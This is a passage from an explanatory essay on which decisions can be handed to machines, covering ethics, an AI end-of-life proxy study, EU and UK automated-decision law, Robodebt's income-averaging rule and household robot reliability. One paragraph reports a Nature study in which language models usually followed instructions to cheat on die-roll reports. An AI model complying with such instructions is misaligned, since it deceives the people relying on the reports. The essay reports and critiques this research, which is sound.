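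This gives Weizenbaum's objection the explanation it lacked. On this view, even a correct decision by a computer is at fault because nobody who could understand its meaning took responsibility for it. *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, makes the related point that a computer might store the fact that torture is wrong, but people understand that fact partly because they have felt pain.

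Susienka's claim covers only decisions within relationships that already carry duties, such as those between doctor and patient or judge and defendant, and it excludes decisions as urgent as those in driving or combat. She does not offer a complete list of which decisions should carry a right to a human decision, because she wants the public to debate that.

Keeping a decision with a person is harder to justify when the person decides worse than the computer. If a computer's treatment choices saved many more patients, a dying patient might reasonably prefer the better treatment to the more respectful process. Moor's medical example is most persuasive here. In many cases the patient can have both, because a doctor can use the computer's advice, make the decision and explain it. But this works only if the doctor really considers the advice. A tired doctor who signs whatever appears on the screen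 neither respects nor protects the patient, and whether human reviewers do better than that in practice is an empirical question.

In the home, the argument applies to fewer decisions than it might seem to. The resident has no relationship of this sort with the electricity company, so nobody wrongs her if the agent pays the bill. But she would be owed a conversation with her daughter and her doctor before a decision to move her into a care home, even if the robot's record of her falls pointed clearly towards a move.

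### An AI proxy at the end of life

Decisions about resuscitation test all of these arguments because they are serious, often irreversible and dependent on the patient's values, and the patient may be unable to speak when they have to be made. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026) built a prototype AI agent to represent such patients and asked 15 participants to train it.

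The participants were 41 to 68 years old, and most had personal or family experience of a life-limiting illness. Six of the 15 could not name anyone they trusted to act for them. In four workshops, they recorded their preferences and then worked through five scenarios with the agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In each scenario, they were asked whether they would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart stopped. The first involved a treatable infection. Later ones involved incurable cancer, severe side effects from chemotherapy, and a long period of dependency that led to a nursing home. In the last, the patient was barely conscious and had weeks to live, the patient's earlier wishes were unclear, and the relatives disagreed.

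The participants and the agent agreed on 86.7% of the decisions, or 65 out of 75 if everyone completed all five scenarios. For comparison, Sim and colleagues cite earlier research in which human proxies misrepresented patients' wishes in about a third of cases.

The two figures do not show that the agent predicts a patient's choices better than a daughter or a husband, because they come from different studies with different tasks, and the participants had just told the agent what they wanted. A fixed rule that requested CPR in the first two scenarios and declined it in the other three might also have matched many people's answers. A fair test would give a relative and an agent the same information about the same patient and compare both with that rule. Even that test could include only patients who are well enough to answer, while a real proxy is needed for those who are not.

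The case for some use of AI is still strong. Written plans for future care are often hard to find when a patient moves between hospitals, and many people do not know they can update them. An agent that asked the resident about her wishes every few months could keep a better record than a ten-year-old form. It might also help someone who has no relatives and whose decisions could otherwise fall to a public guardian who has never met her.

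Moor would focus on whose values the agent applies. If the resident has said clearly that she does not want CPR once she is permanently bedbound, an agent that passes this on is not choosing her values. The last scenario is harder because her wishes are unclear and her family is divided. The agent would have to decide how much weight to give a remark she made years ago, which comes close to ranking her values for her. Susienka's argument also applies, because the relatives are owed an explanation from someone who understands what the death means to them.

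Participants suggested roles for the agent ranging from a tool that helps people think through their wishes to a legal proxy, and one version required a person to sign off. Sim and colleagues favour an "advocate" that learns someone's values over time and speaks for them in discussions about care. The arguments support this role better than a proxy with the final say. The agent could give the doctor the resident's own words, with dates, and point out how the present situation differs from the ones she discussed. A doctor would then decide, after talking to anyone the resident had named. In the study's setting, doctors must already consider the patient's best interests and are not legally bound to follow a care plan or an appointed proxy.

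The decision about whether to attempt CPR needs to be made early. Once a patient's heart has stopped, nobody has time to consult her health care agent or family, and staff will normally start CPR unless someone has already decided against it.

### What experiments can add

Many people share the philosophers' unease. Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, ran nine studies in which participants judged decisions in driving, law, medicine and the military. The participants generally preferred a human to make them, partly because they thought machines could neither fully think nor fully feel. The aversion persisted even when the machine's decision turned out well. The researchers then tried limiting the machine to advice, making it seem more capable of feeling, and making it seem more expert. Some of these changes reduced the aversion, but it was hard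 to remove.

The finding that the dislike persisted despite good outcomes fits Susienka's view that people want more than accuracy from a decision, but it does not show that she is right. People have disliked many things that turned out to be harmless or good, and the participants were reacting to short descriptions in 2018, before most of them had talked to a capable AI system. Someone who reads about a robot surgeon may answer differently from someone whose mother needs the operation. The results are more useful as a warning to hospitals and courts that a change that improves accuracy may still reduce public trust in them.

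Delegation can also change the behaviour of the person who delegates. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (Köbis et al., *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people saw the result of a die roll and could earn more money by falsely reporting a higher number. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report for them and instructed it by writing explicit rules, choosing examples for it to learn from, or setting a goal between accuracy and profit.

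About 95% of people were honest when they reported die rolls themselves, but only 12% to 16% of those who set a goal for the machine were. Choosing examples for the machine also led to more cheating than writing rules. Writing a rule such as "if the die shows two, report six" forces a person to spell out the lie, while turning a dial towards profit leaves the details to the machine. In further studies, people gave written instructions to language models or to other people. They did not always ask the models to cheat more than they asked humans to, but the models were far more likely to follow an instruction to cheat fully. Explicitly forbidding the models to cheat in that task made them follow such instructions less often, but usually did not stop them completely.

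The stakes were small and a die roll is an artificial test, so the percentages would not carry over to insurance claims or tax returns. The experiments also can't show that delegation is wrong in itself, since people who wrote out the rules behaved better than people who only set a goal. They do show a problem that comparing human and machine accuracy would miss. If the daughter tells the software agent to "get Mum the cheapest home insurance", it may leave out last year's burst pipe, a lie she might never have typed into the form herself. A clearer instruction would be to answer every question truthfully and then choose the cheapest policy.

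No experiment can settle which decisions people should keep. Experiments can test factual claims in the arguments, such as whether people feel disrespected by an automated refusal or take less care when they delegate. Someone still has to judge how much those effects matter compared with speed, cost and lives saved.

### What the law reserves for people

Legislators have had to set limits on automated decisions while philosophers still disagree about where those limits should be. The best-known limit is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A standard example is the automatic refusal of an online loan application.

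Despite this right, an organisation may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person give their side, contest the result and have a human intervene. Tighter limits apply to the use of sensitive data such as health records. In many cases, Article 22 therefore guarantees only that a person will review the decision if asked. It does not reserve whole kinds of decisions for people, as Weizenbaum would have done with judging.

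Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company could try to avoid it by having an employee approve each result without reading it. European data protection authorities say that this does not count as human involvement, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice closed another way round the rule in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the agency could say that it had decided nothing, while the bank might be unable to explain the score. Moor's work makes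 a similar distinction between power and ability. On paper the bank had the power to decide, but if it nearly always refuses people with a low score, the score has that power in practice.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organisations may make such decisions automatically. Under the proposal, a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision. Supporters would see this as a clarification, because a lender can always hire someone to read applications, so a strict reading of "necessary" would leave the exception with little use. But a general right to refuse automated decisions would then look more like a set of permissions to make them.

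Britain has already moved further in that direction. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. It allows organisations to make most kinds of significant decision by machine alone, as long as they inform the person affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter conditions still apply where the decision uses sensitive data. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved. If the resident lives in Britain and an algorithm turns down her credit card application, the lender may have acted lawfully, but she can ask for a person to review the decision.

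Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, disregard its output and stop it. For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. In most other cases, a person must be able to step in but does not have to make each decision.

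These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as software for screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The Act would probably not cover a pill dispenser that only follows a timetable, because the Act's definition of AI excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. Other product safety laws can still cover the dispenser.

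In September 2026, California banned firing decisions made by AI alone. Losing a job is the kind of event for which Susienka thinks people are owed a human decision. A ban also protects workers who would be afraid to demand a review. How well it protects them will depend on how much a manager has to do before adopting an AI's recommendation.

Very little of this law applies to decisions the family makes at home. The EU and UK versions of the GDPR exempt what individuals do with personal data for purely household purposes. The resident's bank has to follow the rules on automated decisions when it closes her account, but those rules generally won't stop her and her daughter from letting the software agent decide which relatives to send money to.

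## What fixed rules can safely decide

If a person doesn't have to make a decision, a fixed-rule system is the first kind of machine to try, because it is inexpensive and people can read its rules before relying on them.

### Two machines, rule by rule

The resident has set her thermostat to 20 °C. If it simply turned the heating on below 20 °C and off above it, slight wavering in the sensor's reading could switch the heating on and off even when the room's temperature was steady. Llamas's *On off control with hysteresis* gives the example of a reading that drifts between 24.99 and 25.01 °C around a target of 25 °C. With a single threshold, the controller switches the equipment every time the reading crosses the target. Engineers call this chattering, and it wears out the relay, the electrical switch that turns the equipment on and off.

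Two thresholds solve the problem. ESPHome's *Thermostat Climate Controller*, a guide to open-source software for home devices, gives a default margin of 0.5 °C on each side of the target. In the resident's hall, the rules would be:

1. If the heating is off and the temperature falls to 19.5 °C, turn it on.
2. If the heating is on and the temperature reaches 20.5 °C, turn it off.
3. Otherwise, change nothing.

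At 20 °C the heating may be on or off, depending on whether the hall is warming or cooling, so the thermostat has to store one fact, whether the heating is on. Fluctuations of a hundredth of a degree no longer cause repeated switching, because the hall must warm or cool by a full degree before the next switch. A wider gap would mean less switching but a less even temperature, and someone has to decide which matters more.

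An early robot vacuum had no camera and no trained model. A simplified version of its rules, in order of priority, looks like this:

1. If a sensor underneath detects a drop, stop, back away and turn.
2. If something presses the bumper, back up and turn by a random angle.
3. If the battery is low, stop cleaning and follow the charger's infrared signal.
4. Otherwise, drive forward and clean.

The order of the rules matters because if the battery rule came first, the vacuum could follow the charger's signal off the top of the stairs. The vacuum has no map, but its random turns eventually take it over most of a room, cleaning some patches five times and missing others.

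Anyone who reads these four lines can work out what the vacuum will do. The first three rules each depend on a yes-or-no question, so there are eight combinations, and a tester can try them all in an afternoon. Nobody could test the trained model in the resident's newer vacuum as completely. The rules will be the same next year, although a dusty sensor may be giving them false readings by then.

But a machine can follow every rule and still do the wrong thing, because it responds only to what its sensors detect. ICS Schneider's *Temperaturschalter schaltet zu häufig*, a supplier's guide to temperature switches, describes a cooling unit with its sensor in the stream of cold air. The reading drops soon after cooling starts, so the thermostat turns the unit off while the rest of the space is still warm. A radiator under the resident's thermostat would cause the opposite error and leave her bedroom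 cold. The early vacuum responds to her ankle as it does to a chair leg, and it will drive through spilled soup because it has no rule for it.

### Formulas against experts

Fixed rules suit tasks that need little judgement, such as heating a hall, but they have also done well at work that people usually leave to experts. Psychologists have tested this by having experts and formulas predict the same outcomes, such as a student's grades or a patient's diagnosis, and comparing their accuracy.

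In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed early studies that compared experts' predictions with statistical ones. He counted between 16 and 20, depending on how strictly one chose them. In all but one, the statistical method did about as well as the experts or better.

These formulas usually gave each fact a weight calculated from past cases. Robyn Dawes asked how much the weights mattered in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). His simplest formula left them out:

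score = z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ

Each z is one fact about the person, measured in standard deviations above or below the average, with the sign chosen so that a higher number is associated with a better outcome. An applicant who is 1 standard deviation above average on a test, 0.5 below on past grades and 1 above on references scores 1.5. This is the same kind of sum that Samuel's checkers program used, but with every weight fixed at 1.

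In one of Dawes's examples, human judges predicted the first-year grades of 90 psychology graduate students from ten facts about each. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The equal-weight formula, using the same facts, reached 0.60.

Dawes also had a formula for couples, which subtracts how often they argue from how often they have sex. Harford (2026) recounts in *The surprising power of simple predictions* that all 12 unhappy couples in one set of data argued more often than they had sex, while 28 of the 30 happy couples had sex more often than they argued. The formula was right about 40 of the 42 couples, but the sample is small. The result also shows only that the formula can identify couples who are unhappy now, which is easier than predicting who will divorce.

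The broadest evidence is *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a meta-analysis of 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Mechanical methods, meaning any fixed procedure for combining the facts, were on average about 10% more accurate than experts. They were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts were clearly better in only 6% to 16%. The rest showed little difference. Aegisdottir (2006) reviewed predictions by mental health practitioners and found a similar advantage for statistical methods, of 13% in the most rigorous group of studies.

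An average gain of 10% is modest, and some of the mechanical methods were much more complicated than Dawes's sums. But a formula costs almost nothing to run, so there is reason to use one even when it is only as accurate as human judgment. The results apply only to decisions with a clear standard, in Moor's sense, because the researchers needed an outcome to check the predictions against.

Consistency explains part of a formula's advantage over experts. A formula gives the same answer whenever it receives the same facts, while a doctor may give a symptom more weight on Monday than on Friday, and those shifts add errors. A formula also uses facts that people chose because they went together with the outcome in past cases, whereas many experts never find out how their predictions turned out. Once people know which facts matter and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, the exact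 weights make less difference. Weights calculated from a small sample can even make predictions worse, because they partly reflect chance patterns in that sample.

The philosophers Bishop and Trout conclude that experts should sometimes ignore most of the evidence and decide cases with a formula that a bright eight-year-old could calculate. They add that it takes expertise to find the formula and to recognise a case it doesn't fit.

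### The broken leg

Meehl gave the standard example of a fact that should override a formula. Suppose a formula uses a professor's age, subject and personality to estimate a 90% probability that he will go to the cinema tonight. Then his doctor tells us that the professor has just broken his leg. Nobody sensible would keep the 90% estimate, because the broken leg settles the question even though broken legs are too rare to be included in the formula.

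The pill dispenser's schedule suits the resident on nearly every day of the year. The morning of vomiting is a "broken-leg" case, in which one fact outside the schedule matters more than everything in it.

The broken-leg exception is easy to abuse. An expert who overrides the formula whenever a case feels special brings back the inconsistency that the formula removed. Grove and colleagues found that experts did relatively worse when they had interviews to draw on, so extra impressions do not reliably help. The exception should cover facts that other people can confirm and that plainly change the outcome. For example, several hours of vomiting would justify ringing the pharmacist, but seeming a bit tired would not justify skipping a tablet.

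### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a rule that fits in a few lines, and it did enormous harm. It ran from 2015 to 2019 and was meant to recover overpaid social security benefits. The benefit for each fortnight depended on the person's earnings in that fortnight, which recipients reported themselves, but the tax office's figures covered the whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme, sets out the steps:

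1. Take the person's earnings for the year from the tax office.
2. Divide them equally among the fortnights of that year.
3. Compare this average with the earnings the person reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. If the average is higher, ask the person to show that they did not under-report.
5. If they fail to show it, demand back the benefit that the supposed extra earnings would have cost them.

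Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the next 13 on benefits with no earnings. She reports this correctly. Her earnings for the year are A$26,000, so the rule treats her as earning A$1,000 in every fortnight.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings under the rule | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
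| Error | −A$1,000 | +A$1,000 |

Over the whole year the errors cancel out. But the scheme checked only the fortnights when she was on benefits, and in those the error always overstates her income, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000. If, for simplicity, her benefit was A$600 a fortnight and fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned, then under the rule she should have received only A$100 a fortnight. She would get a demand for 13 × A$500 = A$6,500 even though she owes nothing.

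The rule gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia's ruling in a class action by people who had received these demands, pointed out that many benefit recipients have casual, part-time or intermittent work. The social security researcher Peter Whiteford explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that the rule also misjudges students, because the academic and tax years do not coincide. People tend to claim benefits when their earnings drop, so the rule was least accurate for the people it was used on.

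To challenge a debt, recipients in practice needed payslips from the period, according to AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023), and some of the supposed overpayments went back to 2010. Without payslips, they could not prove that they had told the truth. The government could take the money from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

Automation also multiplied the error. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* reports that the system was meant to handle as many cases in a week as staff had handled in a year. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Justice Beach (2026) states that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The judge also refers to many documented deaths connected with the debts.

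The rule's rigidity alone doesn't explain the failure, since a thermostat is just as rigid. The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme called the system "extremely rigid", as iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reports. Anyone who worked through an example like the one above could have seen the averaging error, and government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful.

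A readable rule protects people only if someone independent reads it and can have it withdrawn. The warning did not stop the scheme because the people with the power to stop it did not hear it in time or did not act on it. The Royal Commission found that the proposal put to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention the averaging or the legal problem. In 2017 the Ombudsman investigated and concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that one official had misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal and another had misled the Ombudsman. It found that both had acted corruptly and cleared the other four people it investigated. A tribunal that hears appeals against government decisions had also repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt, but the government continued the scheme.

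In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts from averages alone, and the next year it agreed to cancel the existing ones. In 2023 the Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", words Prime Minister Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. A 2021 settlement provided A$112 million, and a second in June 2026 added A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

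None of this contradicts the research on formulas, because researchers had checked those formulas against real outcomes. The same kind of check on Robodebt, comparing its averages with the payslips of a few hundred recipients, would have exposed the problem before the first letter went out. The authority given to the rule mattered too. A gap between two sets of figures can be a fair reason for a caseworker to look at a file, but Robodebt treated the gap as a debt whenever the person could not explain it.

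### When a fixed rule is enough

These cases suggest four conditions for letting a fixed rule make an important decision. No study has tested them together, but each corresponds to something that went wrong in Robodebt.

| Condition | Thermostat | Robodebt | Pill dispenser |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs measure what matters | Yes, if the sensor is in a good place | No: yearly earnings stood in for fortnightly ones | For some medicines |
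| People know the exceptions and have provided for them | Mostly: hard frost, a broken boiler | No: irregular work was common, and recipients had to prove it | Some of them |
| Errors surface quickly | Yes: she feels cold | No: demands arrived years later | A missed dose, yes; a wrong dose, often not |
| The person affected can contest the result | Yes: she turns the dial | Barely: she needed old payslips | Only with help |

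The conditions matter less when mistakes do little harm. The early vacuum fails the first condition because it responds to bumps and drops without detecting where the dirt is, but the worst result is usually a dusty corner.

The fourth condition is already partly law, since data protection rules let people contest many automated decisions. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) went further for automated government decisions, recommending a clear route to a review, a plain-language explanation of the process, and publication of the rules so that independent experts could check them. An explanation alone would have been little use to someone with no payslips. A fairer rule would have required the department to find evidence of fortnightly earnings before it claimed a debt.

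A fixed rule can safely handle some of the work that the household gives its software agent. The resident's usual electricity bill needs only a direct debit, an instruction that lets the supplier collect what she owes from her bank account. The supplier has to tell her before the amount changes, the payment appears on her statement, and under the British scheme her bank must refund a payment taken in error. The agent could pay the bill, but it would then have access to her money while reading messages from strangers. She can keep the agent for letters that no rule covers.

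The pill dispenser is harder to judge because the answer depends on the medicine. For a blood-pressure tablet that she takes every morning at a fixed dose, the dispenser needs little besides the time. Doctors adjust the dose of warfarin, which prevents blood clots, according to regular blood tests. The dispenser has no access to the results, so someone has to change its schedule whenever a test leads to a new dose. The dispenser also cannot decide when she needs a painkiller, but it can enforce a minimum gap between doses and a daily maximum.

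Before the pharmacist loads the machine, she and the doctor should list the exceptions, such as illness, a hospital stay, a changed prescription or a late dose. Rules can cover some of these. For example, a rule can delay the next release after a late dose, so that the resident never gets two tablets too close together.

The "unwell" button covers illness, but it should not hold every drug, because suddenly stopping some, including certain heart and epilepsy medicines, is dangerous. The doctor should decide in advance, for each drug, whether pressing the button holds the dose. Every press should also alert the pharmacist, so that one held dose does not become a week of missed doses.

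Some errors are noticed much sooner than others. An alarm can sound within the hour if the resident leaves a tablet in the tray, but if the pharmacist loads tablets of the wrong strength, the dispenser will release them on schedule for weeks, and the first sign may be a fall. Even with the same dispenser, a second person checking the tablets at each refill would catch most such mistakes, and a weekly blood-pressure reading could reveal others.

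The resident also needs a way to object when the box is locked. If she thinks a tablet is wrong, she should be able to leave it in the tray and speak to the pharmacist that day, and the pharmacist should be able to change the schedule. This only works if she notices that something is wrong. If she is too confused to press a button or pick up the phone, the dispenser will still release the tablet at eight, so someone needs to ring or visit when she doesn't answer the alarm.

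## What household robots that learn can safely decide

Nobody could write fixed rules for tidying the resident's living room. On a Sunday evening there are slippers on the rug, a mug on the arm of the sofa, two days' newspapers and, half under a cushion, a card in her late sister's handwriting. By next Sunday the objects and their places will be different. *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy*, a post by the Californian humanoid robot maker Figure, describes other difficulties, such as pillows that change shape when the robot handles them and narrow gaps between furniture. A robot that copes with this has to rely on trained models, so the family can't read its rules beforehand as they could the early vacuum's.

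Like tidying the hall, the job involves several decisions. The robot has to recognise the card, judge whether it is rubbish, and pick it up without creasing it or knocking over the mug. Different parts of the robot make these decisions, and a good result for one part is weak evidence that the others work well.

### From a request to a movement

Makers divide the work differently, but four layers give a reasonable picture of most designs.

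A household robot's cameras, touch sensors and joint sensors feed a trained model that recognises objects and estimates where they are. A planner then turns the request into steps, such as "put the slippers by the door". In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review of robots' abilities for the research institute Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) expect general-purpose language models to do more of this planning, including deciding where objects belong. The robot maker Figure has already connected its robots to OpenAI's models for this purpose.

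Another trained model, the learned controller, turns each step into joint movements. In Figure's *Helix* design, a slow model handles the goal while a fast one adjusts the robot's movements 200 times a second. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a later version that adds a learned layer for balance and whole-body movement. That layer, trained in simulation and on more than 1,000 hours of recorded human motion, replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

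The lowest layer sets fixed limits on force, speed and contact. For example, a rule can stop the robot's hand from closing further once it presses with more than a set force, regardless of the output of the models in higher layers.

| Layer | What it settles about the card | A possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The white shape under the cushion is a card with writing on it | Taking it for a paper napkin |
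| Planner | Whether it goes in the bin, goes in a tray or stays where it is | Throwing away a keepsake |
| Learned controller | How to reach past the mug and which fingers to use | Creasing the card or spilling the tea |
| Fixed limits | How hard the hand may press and how fast the arm may swing | A limit that is too high for an older person's wrist |

Nobody can approve 200 adjustments a second, so anyone who uses such a robot has delegated its individual movements completely. People can only shape those movements beforehand, through training and limits, or stop the robot. The planner works slowly enough for a person to check its decisions. For example, the robot could show "card: bin" on a screen and wait for an answer.

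The layers are not always this separate. Helix 02 connects every sensor to every motor through a single network. Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* explains that an earlier version folded towels without building any explicit description of the objects in front of it. That works well for towels, which have no fixed shape. But a robot designed this way may have no list of recognised objects where the daughter could look up how it had classified the card.

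People can check the fixed limits much more thoroughly, and the effect of a speed limit is easy to calculate. A robot of mass m moving at speed v has kinetic energy ½mv². NEO, a home robot from the company 1X, weighs 30 kg, according to SMARTmania's Czech article *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, so it has 15 joules at 1 metre per second and 3.75 joules at half that speed. Reducing the moving mass also lowers the energy. Embodied AI (2026), a Swiss company, puts the motors of its factory robot AIR in the torso, so that the arms are light and give way on contact.

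A speed limit does not limit the energy of a fall. If NEO fell and its centre of mass dropped by 0.8 metres, the fall would release about 30 × 9.8 × 0.8 = 235 joules, nearly 16 times the robot's kinetic energy when walking. Cutting the power makes a robot vacuum safe, but it could make a two-legged robot fall on someone. AIR avoids part of this problem by running on wheels.

The limits don't protect the card either, because the robot needs the same gentle grip to put it in the tray as to put it in the bin.

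### Figure's trial in 30 homes

A robot that works in its maker's laboratory may fail in a house with different furniture. *π0.5* (2025), a post by the robotics company Physical Intelligence, calls this the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of dexterity. In September 2026 Figure, another robotics company, published a trial of robots running its Helix 2.5 model in 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes that had contributed no training data. The robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds, completing 56% of the tasks, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. A version without pretraining completed 9%. Pretraining is the general training that a model receives before it learns particular tasks, and here it used Index, Figure's large collection of data on human behaviour.

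The scoring was strict, according to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026). In the living room, the robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys into a basket, with at most a minute per toy. It had three minutes to fold each towel so that the corners lay within about an inch of each other. Partial success earned no credit, and a run counted as a failure if a person had to intervene for safety. The toys, towels and bedding were new to the robot. The two versions had the same design and the same training on the three tasks, so the comparison is good evidence that pretraining caused the improvement.

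*Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, reports that the robot succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts. If the attempts were independent, sampling error alone would put the success rate between about 52% and 61%, but the true uncertainty is wider because many attempts shared a home. Gulf News notes that the results come from Figure and have not been independently peer reviewed. Figure itself cautions that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved.

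The trial is of limited use to the resident because the robot did not have to make the hardest decision, which is whether something is rubbish. It was told that every toy belonged in the basket. The 56% therefore measures how well the robot perceives and handles things in an unfamiliar house, and is no evidence of how it would judge the card.

The overall rate also combines very different failures. A run counted as a failure whether the robot left a teddy bear under the sofa or somebody had to stop it before it hurt someone. The resident would need to know how many of the failures were dangerous.

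### Robots for hire and the people who steer them

The robots that households can order or hire depend on people much more than Figure's trial might suggest. 1X offers NEO for $20,000 or $499 a month and planned its first US deliveries for 2026. Market Business News reports that NEO will arrive with basic autonomy and that owners can book remote supervision for harder tasks. OODA Loop's *1x neo household robot set to launch by the end of 2026* adds that 1X had not said which functions would work without human help at launch.

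During a remote session, a 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset sees through the robot's cameras and directs its movements. The owner must schedule the session and approve the employee's access, and lights on the robot's head change colour while a person is in control. SMARTmania also describes an early press trial in which a person controlled all the robot's movements. The robot took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one garment, and it nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. Cooking will be blocked at first.

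Tau Robotics sends humanoid robots, usually two per visit, to clean selected customers' homes in San Francisco for $30 an hour. *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (Maxam, 2026) reports that in December 2026 a person still operated each robot from a central location, with help from AI. Tau's chief executive similarly admitted that AI cannot yet fully control a humanoid without human intervention, according to HuffPost's Greek report *Σαν Φρανσίσκο*. Newsit's *Ρομπότ στο Σαν Φρανσίσκο κάνει σκούπισμα, σφουγγάρισμα και το σπίτι «λαμπίκο»* reports that one customer found the robot sprayed and wiped a surface fairly well but did less well on the bath.

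According to PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco*, Tau excludes work involving ladders, biohazards, medication or cash even with a person in control, and it requires an adult to stay at home for the whole visit. These limits are sensible, though having to stay home makes the service less useful to someone who wants cleaning done while she is out.

When a robot is controlled remotely, a human operator decides what happens to the card. She would recognise handwriting and might put the card aside, a kind of judgement that Figure's trial did not test. But she doesn't know that the resident's sister has died, so she would be relying on common sense alone. She can also see into the home. 1X promises to blur people in the picture, but SMARTmania notes that this does not hide the letters on the table. Remote control also makes these services poor evidence of what the robot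 can do on its own, because the operator may be the one who cleaned the kitchen.

Rivière and Denain give a better picture of autonomous performance by rating each task separately, as of February 2026. Their rating "validated in lab" means that robots had shown most of the necessary abilities with reasonable reliability in controlled settings.

| Task | Rating | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Folding laundry | Validated in lab | Physical Intelligence reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, and 75% on harder items such as jeans |
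| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in lab | A robot worked in unfamiliar homes but often needed more than one try |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | Robots could load a dishwasher, but none had cleaned a whole kitchen |
| Taking out the rubbish | Significant limits in lab | No robot had shown that it could lift a bag out of an indoor bin and close it |
| Watering plants | Significant limits in lab | One robot poured water on leaves and the floor |
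| Cooking simple meals | Early research | No general-purpose robot had made pasta or a salad |

Figure's later trial covered 30 unfamiliar homes, which strengthens the case for tidying, beds and towels. Success rates are highest for narrower work. A robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with 99.4% success and no human intervention. Napkins are nearly identical, unlike the resident's laundry, which includes a cardigan with buttons and a silk scarf.

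### What 99% reliability means over a day

A household robot makes so many movements that it can make many mistakes even with a success rate as high as DYNA's. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, give the example of a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time. If it makes 10,000 movements a day, it makes 100 mistakes a day.

Mistakes also accumulate within a task. If a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent, then

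chance of finishing without an error = pⁿ.

A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time would finish a 50-step task without an error about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). To finish 99% of such tasks without an error, it would need to get about 99.98% of the steps right.

The same formula helps to interpret Figure's result. Suppose the robot has 14 toys to pick up and finishes the whole job 56% of the time. It would succeed with each toy about 96% of the time, since 0.96¹⁴ is roughly 0.56. This is only an illustration, because the published 56% is an average over three tasks. A strict score for the whole task can make a fairly capable robot look poor, and people who see only a short video of one successful grasp can overestimate what the robot can do.

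A robot that notices and repairs its mistakes is considerably more likely to complete a long task correctly, even if its first attempts are no more reliable. If it repairs a fraction r of its mistakes, the chance that a step ends in an unrepaired mistake falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − r). For a robot that gets 99% of steps right on the first attempt, repairing nine mistakes in ten raises the success rate per step to 99.9% and the chance of finishing 50 steps with no unrepaired mistakes from 60% to 95%.

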